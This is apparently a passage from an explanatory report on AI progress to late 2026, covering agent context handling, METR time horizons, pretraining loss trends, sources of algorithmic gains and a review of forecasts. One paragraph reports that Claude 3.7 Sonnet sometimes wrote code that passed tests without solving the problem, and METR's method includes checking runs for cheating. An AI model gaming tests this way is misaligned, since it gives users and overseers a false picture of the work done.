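
Every file an agent opens takes up part of its context window, so a long task eventually fills it. DeepSeek tested several remedies on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. When the window was 80% full, the software either had the model summarize its work or deleted some or all of the earlier tool results. Summaries raised the score from the low fifties to 60.2%. Deleting all the tool results raised it to 67.6%, possibly because the model could start again without its earlier false leads. Deleting everything would be a poor choice for a programming project, where agents instead keep notes and unfinished work in files.

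An agent can also give parts of a task to copies of itself. Each copy has its own context window and returns only its findings. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a lead agent with several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on the company's internal research test. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and much of the gain probably came from the extra computation.

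Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to divide work between a lead agent and helpers. It applied reinforcement learning to the lead agent and kept the helpers' parameters fixed. At first it also rewarded the lead agent for using helpers, because the agent otherwise tended to do everything itself. On BrowseComp, the score rose from 60.6% for a single agent to 78.4% with helpers. A single agent that cleared its context reached 74.9%, so most of the improvement did not require helpers, whose main advantage was speed.

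In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. Each copy claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, so that the others would choose something else. This worked while there were many separate tests to pass. But when the copies tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with an existing compiler, which gave each copy different files to debug. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines and cost about $20,000 to write.

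### The main releases

The scores in this table come from the developers, who do not all use the same harness. The time horizons come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, so the later horizons are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Model | Release | SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs (%) | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
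| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 62.3 | 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 72.5 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 74.9 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.2 | about 4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 80.8 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | 16 hours or more |

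Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer at once or reason first, up to a limit that the developer set. Anthropic released it together with Claude Code, a program that lets the model edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. The company acknowledged that the model sometimes wrote code that passed the tests without solving the problem, as one might expect after training on automatic checks. According to Anthropic, Claude 4 took such shortcuts less often. It could also use tools while reasoning.

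GPT-5 scored 150 on the capability index, only one point above o3, but it changed what most people used. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented it as a single system for all users, including free ones, with a router that sent easy requests to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model. Sam Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. The router failed on launch day, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for subscribers after many complained about losing it.

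Google's Gemini 3 was an early public sign that pretraining was improving again. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited both pretraining and post-training for the model's gains, and wrote that the step up from Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed within a week at a third of the price of earlier Opus models. Opus 4.6 added a context window of a million tokens and software for running teams of agents. Anthropic then released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws.

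OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was in use by October 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls the improvement in pretraining from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap. Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks that autumn. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and the newest Gemini 4 model, Neon, third. Neon matched Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task, according to the firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

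### How METR measures time horizons

Scores on SWE-bench hardly changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while the time horizon more than doubled. A fixed benchmark runs out of room, but researchers can extend a scale of task lengths by adding longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can score. In one eight-hour example from the newsletter Understanding AI, the programmer has to speed up software for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics processors.
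2. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where good timings are missing, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.
3. It runs the AI agent six times on each task and looks for attempts that cheated.
4. It fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

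Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the model should succeed on 23% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate is an average over tasks, some of which an agent completes much more reliably than others. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

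In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds. With the larger set of tasks introduced in January 2026, the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 was three to four months. Doubling every three and a half months multiplies the horizon by nearly 11 each year, compared with about 3.3 for doubling every seven months. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

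### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, whereas most work depends on knowledge of a particular project. People new to a project are slower, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer, not by someone who knows the code. Automatic scoring also overstates how much of a model's work is usable. In one METR study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 programming tasks, but none of its solutions was ready to use without further work.

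The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If horizons double every three and a half months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given level by only about four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its longest tasks to its best people, but this possible bias remains untested.

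*WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the same idea to different machine learning tasks, using a language model to estimate how long each would take a person. A single trend fitted the results from June 2023 to February 2026 well. The task lengths are not comparable with METR's, because they are estimates for a person working without AI, while METR let people use language models on some of its longest tasks. Exponential growth therefore seems more certain than any particular number of hours.

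### The jump with Mythos Preview

Anthropic rates its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes internal benchmarks. Up to Opus 4.6, its models' best scores rose almost linearly, by about 16 points a year. Mythos Preview, announced two months after Opus 4.6, scored roughly 8 points higher on Anthropic's chart, compared with the fewer than 3 points that two months would have added at the old rate.

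In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic calculated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the acceleration began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was only about 1 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also cost five times as much as Opus, which suggests a larger model. A one-time increase in size could produce a jump like this without speeding up later progress.

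Later models' scores suggest that the change at Mythos Preview was more than a jump. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charted the same index with some unreleased models included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart in several ways and found that the data fitted a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. According to dprkay, METR's assessment argues against a jump alone.

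Reinforcement learning may explain the steeper slope. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of comments on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's index scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's scores sped up once, so Anthropic may have scaled up reasoning training later than OpenAI did. But reinforcement learning can't explain the change in OpenAI's pretraining loss, because that loss is measured before any reinforcement learning.

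### OpenAI's loss since early 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the newer rate, the typical probability of the correct token rises by about 17% a year. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the result does not depend on it. But the second line covers only about nine months and few models, so its exact slope is uncertain.

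overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures in Pachocki's post. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, where the probability is about one half. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get there from 0.76 in about five or six months.

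### Why the loss fell faster

The bend in the curve may not be real. OpenAI changed its tokenizer in 2024, too early to have caused the bend, but the small test set is a more serious problem. If OpenAI's own models wrote some of the code in it, later models trained on similar text would also predict that code more accurately, and the published figures don't rule this out.

The chart also dates models by their release, and a company can keep building new products on an old base model. OpenAI seems to have done so up to GPT-5.2, which would make the line too flat before 2026 and too steep afterwards. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average, about twice the earlier rate but only about a quarter of the recent one.

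gw offers an explanation that fits this pattern. Greg Brockman described Spud, an OpenAI model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems with scaling up pretraining, it could apply the accumulated research and use the processors it had added in the meantime for several larger runs. By gw's reckoning, five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2, enough time for a large run of three or four months.

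Larger training runs alone probably weren't enough to produce these gains. Starting from GPT-4's estimated compute, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that even unlimited compute and data would lower the loss by only 0.083, but the loss actually fell by about 0.15, to 0.76. The formula comes from small models and ordinary text, so this is only a rough check. Kaplan also reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities.

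Better data probably contributed to that progress. Patel and Han found that it contributed more than better models did between 2019 and 2025, though only in small training runs. But data improved gradually, so it can explain a sudden bend only if OpenAI applied several years of improvements at once, in which case the explanation is again delayed research.

AI-assisted research would matter most for the future, because better models could speed up work on their successors. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress there. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR (2026) had also urged caution about researchers' own earlier estimates of a twofold to fourfold gain in productivity. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced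 programmers using much weaker models believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower.

The timing also makes it unlikely that AI assistance started the acceleration. OpenAI must have done much of the research behind its early 2026 models in 2024 and 2025, when the best agents had time horizons of a few hours at most. Pachocki expects an avalanche of pretraining advances in 2027 at the earliest. Delayed research combined with larger training runs therefore best explains why the acceleration began, though AI assistance may have helped to sustain it. If a backlog of research was the main cause, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up that backlog.

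It is also unclear why progress on the capability indexes did not speed up along with the improvement in loss. METR hypothesized in December 2026 that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Pretraining loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, while most benchmarks let a model reason at length. A base model that benefited less from long reasoning could therefore improve sharply in loss without an equal gain on the indexes.

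## How much compute, data, architecture and post-training each contributed

Developers rarely changed one thing at a time. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, for example, OpenAI apparently increased compute, used newer text and added RLHF. The improvements also depended on one another. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning worked on V3 but not on two smaller models, so R1's performance came partly from V3's pretraining.

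Laboratories keep much of the evidence secret because it would help their rivals. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's October 2026 assessment removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The categories also overlap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that it takes a lot of engineering to keep ever faster processors busy in ever larger clusters. Outsiders see only a bigger training run, so that work looks to them like growth in compute.

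### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually compare improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to provide the same benefit. If an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and a new method needs C/f, the gain is f. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this by plotting capability against compute and showing that a better method shifts the curve to the left.

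In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. With its 2025 methods, it would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model. The gain from better methods is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3. Compute grew threefold, so compute and methods contributed roughly equally to a combined tenfold improvement.

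The compute-equivalent gain changes if the company tests its new methods at the old scale. Suppose a model trained with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP is only as good as one trained with the 2025 methods and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The gain is then 2.5 instead of 3.3, because some of the new methods help more in larger runs. A compute-equivalent gain therefore depends on the amount of compute and the older method used for comparison.

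### Estimates for pretraining

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted scaling laws to the results of hundreds of language models to estimate how much less compute later models needed for the same performance. The compute needed fell about 2.8-fold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The compute developers used grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. Measured in powers of ten, compute therefore contributed about 60% of the combined growth and better methods about 40%.

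Later models were usually also larger, so a statistical fit can easily attribute gains from compute to the passage of time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for such biases might reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten. In their own experiments, they changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimizer or position encoding, and measured the compute it then needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the recurrent network that transformers replaced, while the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

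The advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's 7.9-fold advantage at an easy loss target became 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gave these gains over an LSTM:

| Source of the gain | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
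|---|---|---|
| Transformer in place of LSTM | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better data and tokenizers, which the total leaves out, may explain some of the difference. At a budget of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain from a decade of better algorithms might be 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware expected under Moore's law.

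This makes yearly rates of progress hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of a modern mixture-of-experts model over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year simply because developers keep using more compute, while its advantage over a dense transformer stays at about twofold. I calculate from their figures that the advantage over an LSTM roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

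The size of these gains is much less certain than their growth with scale. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation that is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's curve. Better tuning might also improve the LSTMs, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs.

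Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of data from that of models. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses aren't comparable when the training data differs. At the largest budget, better data brought a 12.0-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The two effects were mostly independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores.

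The result may not hold for frontier models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large ones can learn from a huge, mixed corpus. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer has to repeat it. Patel and Han also think the main value of better models was making large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, which a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure.

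### Why the yearly rates differ

If the two gains are independent, they multiply to 12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44, or about 1.9-fold a year over six years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated about sixfold a year, which would compound to almost 47,000-fold over the same period. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the paper used benchmark scores and the method that underlies the capability index.

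| Study | Evidence | Gain per year | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | Excluded |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1 | Excluded |
| Patel and Han | Small runs with recipes and data from 2019–2025 | 1.9 | Excluded |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark scores of finished models | about 6 | Included |

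Post-training is probably the main reason for the gap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after pretraining add a further threefold a year. Multiplying that by 1.9 gives 5.7, which is close to sixfold, though such a rough estimate could easily match by luck. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) likewise gives guesses of about 4.5-fold a year with reinforcement learning included and somewhat less than threefold for loss alone.

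Patel and Han's largest runs also used only about a millionth of the compute of a frontier model, so their results may not hold at that scale. They could test only public recipes and datasets, and laboratories may have better ones. The sixfold rate, on the other hand, may overstate gains in training efficiency, because newer models are more likely to have trained on material that resembles the benchmarks, or on the output of larger models whose compute isn't counted in their own total.

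Even for public training recipes, the estimated gain can depend on the test used. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* credits a newer optimizer, Muon, with a twofold gain alone, and finds a gain of more than tenfold on HellaSwag across several families of open models. But a single benchmark is weak evidence, and Gemini Ultra's results showed that training data can easily raise a HellaSwag score.

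### Post-training at equal pretraining loss

Comparing models with almost the same pretraining loss can show what post-training adds. Kaplan used several such models in December 2026 to argue that loss alone is a poor measure of capability. The figures below are from his charts, as given in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the capability index. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the informal name of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

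| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), so the losses of GPT and Claude models are not comparable.

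o1 predicted text no better than GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5, with a much larger pretraining run, gained only 10 points over GPT-4o. Among the Claude models, most of the gain came with 3.7 Sonnet, the first that could reason before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as ten times the pretraining compute.

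The comparison holds the base model's skill at prediction roughly constant, so it shows that most of the improvement came from something else. It doesn't show how much came from reinforcement learning, because o1 and o3 also write far more before they answer, which uses extra compute on every question. Base models with the same loss may also differ in other ways. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and a company could add mathematics to its pretraining data without changing that loss much.

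How much post-training contributes depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues compared open base models with the best post-trained models that used the same pretraining compute. The base models came close to the best post-trained models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, but scored far lower on hard mathematics and on following formatting instructions. Post-training evidently adds much more to reasoning and usability than to knowledge.

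Post-training has continued to matter in 2026. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248, while the index score rose from 169.9 to 174.6. An unreleased Anthropic model from November reached a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3, so better pretraining probably also contributed to the latest gains.

### Does algorithmic progress depend on compute?

Kaplan has said that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. This fits the disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The leaked estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so these Claude models used at most five times as much compute about three years later. Over three years, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency compounds to 216-fold, a 2.8-fold gain to 22-fold and a 1.9-fold gain to about 7-fold. At any of these rates, efficiency would have grown more than compute.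 Between 2012 and 2023, by contrast, compute grew far more than efficiency.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the disclosed figure includes post-training, but the figure covers only "most" models. A commenter there notes that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure also describes only single training runs. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

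Algorithmic progress could depend on compute because new methods help only in large runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* raises the question of whether past progress would have looked slower if fewer data centres had been built. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that it would have for the years up to 2023. Scale dependence explains much less of the progress since GPT-4 in models that used at most five times its compute. If the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, a fivefold increase multiplies it by only about 1.7.

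Researchers may also need a lot of compute to discover better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that half of the innovations it catalogued would have been possible with either no more compute than GPT-2's training run or only eight Nvidia H100 processors. But this count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. The transformer needed only eight processors, while Chinchilla took hundreds of training runs. Small experiments can also miss methods that help only at scale.

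The amount of compute used in the final training run therefore seems to have become less important, but research still depends on compute. OpenAI's projected research spending rose in 2025 even though its final training run shrank. Kaplan's statement is probably right about individual models, but it doesn't show that a company with few processors could have made the same progress.

### The main cause of each step

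The ratings below refer to the main cause of each step, not to an exact share of the credit.

| Step | Best-supported main cause | Confidence | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific networks to GPT-1 and BERT, 2018 | Pretraining on unlabelled text | High | GPT-1 lost much more without pretraining than with an LSTM in place of the transformer |
| GPT-1 to GPT-2, 2018–2019 | More parameters and more varied text | Medium | OpenAI changed both at once |
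| GPT-2 to GPT-3, 2019–2020 | More training compute | High | The design was nearly the same, and scores rose across eight model sizes |
| Gopher to Chinchilla, 2021–2022 | Better balance of parameters and data | High | The two models used similar compute and text |
| GPT-3 to ChatGPT, 2020–2022 | Instruction tuning and RLHF | Medium | People strongly preferred tuned models, but ChatGPT also had a better base model |
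| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, 2022–2023 | A larger pretraining run | Medium | The base model already had most of the exam ability, but OpenAI withheld its compute and data |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2023–2024 | Better data and more efficient training | Low | The companies published few details |
| GPT-4o to o1 and o3, 2024–2025 | Reinforcement learning, together with longer reasoning | High | Index scores rose by up to 22 points at almost the same pretraining loss |
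| Reasoning models to agents, 2025 | Reinforcement learning on tasks with tools | Medium | DeepSeek's experiments support it, but base models and harnesses improved too |
| Early to late 2026 | Better pretraining | Low | OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but the index did not speed up to match |

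## Which advances were forecast and which surprised

People's memories of what they expected are unreliable, so forecasts written down in advance are better evidence. Few precise forecasts about language models predate August 2021. That month Jacob Steinhardt, whose group at Berkeley had helped create the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, started a contest to forecast progress on them.

### MATH, MMLU and Minerva

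Professional forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best scores on several benchmarks on 30 June 2022 and on the same date in the next three years. They expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in the first year and the best MMLU score to reach 57.1%. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) reported actual scores of 50.3% and 68%, both of which the forecasters had considered very unlikely. Progress in recognising images altered to fool a computer was slower than they predicted.

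The MATH record came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts. Steinhardt noted in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* that the version with 540 billion parameters scored only 7 points higher than the one with 62 billion. Most of the jump therefore came from combining known methods, a gain that a forecaster could not have extrapolated from past scores.

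By coincidence, Google published Minerva on the day of the deadline. If it had waited a day, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. But the forecasters had not expected about 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was too fast. The contest's software also limited how much uncertainty they could express. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, had no such limit and gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would exceed 50.3% by 2026.

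The next round of forecasts was more accurate. By June 2023, a fine-tuned GPT-4 had scored 69.6% on MATH, and GPT-4 itself had scored 86.4% on MMLU. Both results were well within the ranges Steinhardt had published in July 2022, according to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He had also correctly expected larger models to bring most of the gains on MMLU. The contest's forecasters did well on MATH but underestimated progress on MMLU, where they had expected about 72.5%.

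### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (generalists with very good records in earlier forecasting contests). This table shows the average probabilities, in percent, that they gave to what later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2 | 25.0 |
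| QuALITY score reached (questions on long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems that require full proofs. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had solved five of them and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. No model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest.

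The four outcomes are closely related, so they count as fewer than four separate failures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the participants were far too optimistic about clean hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Across all the questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the current trend.

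### Expert surveys after ChatGPT

AI researchers' long-range forecasts moved much earlier after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. Between 2016 and 2022 the date had moved by only about a year, according to AI Impacts, which runs the surveys.

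The dates themselves are not very reliable. The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers* reports a 50% date of 2116 for the full automation of all occupations, down from 2164 in the earlier survey. The 2116 date is 69 years later than the one for machines outperforming people at every task, though such machines could presumably do every job soon afterwards. This gap suggests that the wording of the question strongly affected the answers. The shift towards earlier dates is more informative, because it appeared with both wordings. But GPT-4 also came out between the two surveys, so ChatGPT may not have been the main cause of the shift.

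### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the best results of 2025. Most worked in AI and expected rapid progress. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so the table gives some starting scores from before and after the announcement.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
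| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, with errors in both directions. The revenue forecast was much too low, partly because it started from an outdated figure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the correct starting figure at about $6.4 billion. The more optimistic forecasters might have tripled that, but the result would still have been only about $19 billion.

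Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, took part and made similar errors. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. FrontierMath was an exception because o3 raised the best score twelvefold about a week after she submitted her forecast.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI systems that automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group calculated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. It raised the figure to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* in August 2026, but the new figure excluded some of the old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks.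 The group had also expected China to merge its AI projects by then, which had apparently not happened.

### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 have more often been too low. In January Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by December. The next month Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

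In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about the 80% time horizon, which was then 1.5 hours. They expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), Mythos Preview was measured at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The model also jumped above Anthropic's earlier trend on its capability index.

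Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index has held up better. She expected the best score to rise from 154 to 169 over the year, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June, about halfway through the predicted rise.

Progress on specific tasks was less even. She gave an 80% chance that a model would solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad, and several systems achieved perfect scores. She gave a 20% chance that AI could write a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August she thought AI had met this standard in spirit, though perhaps not in the quality of its writing. But in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she judged AI still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

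Experts may have underestimated AI most on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

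The low figure for 2027 was reasonable because the question required official recognition, and the prize's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in Reynolds' *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, put the chance at 2% for 2027 for this reason, but at 40% for 2030. Other forecasters gave low numbers because they doubted, mistakenly, it now seems, that language models could produce the new ideas such problems require.

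### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss much more accurately than anyone in these contests predicted test scores. According to its technical report, it trained small models in the same way as GPT-4 and fitted the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the training compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards c as compute grows. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and the final loss on its own code matched it closely.

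OpenAI also used models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve certain HumanEval programming problems. Most of these predictions were good, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Developers can therefore predict some abilities if they choose the task in advance and small models already succeed at it occasionally.

A model's loss alone is not enough to predict which abilities it will have. When OpenAI published its loss record in November 2026, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase.

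### The dispute over emergent abilities

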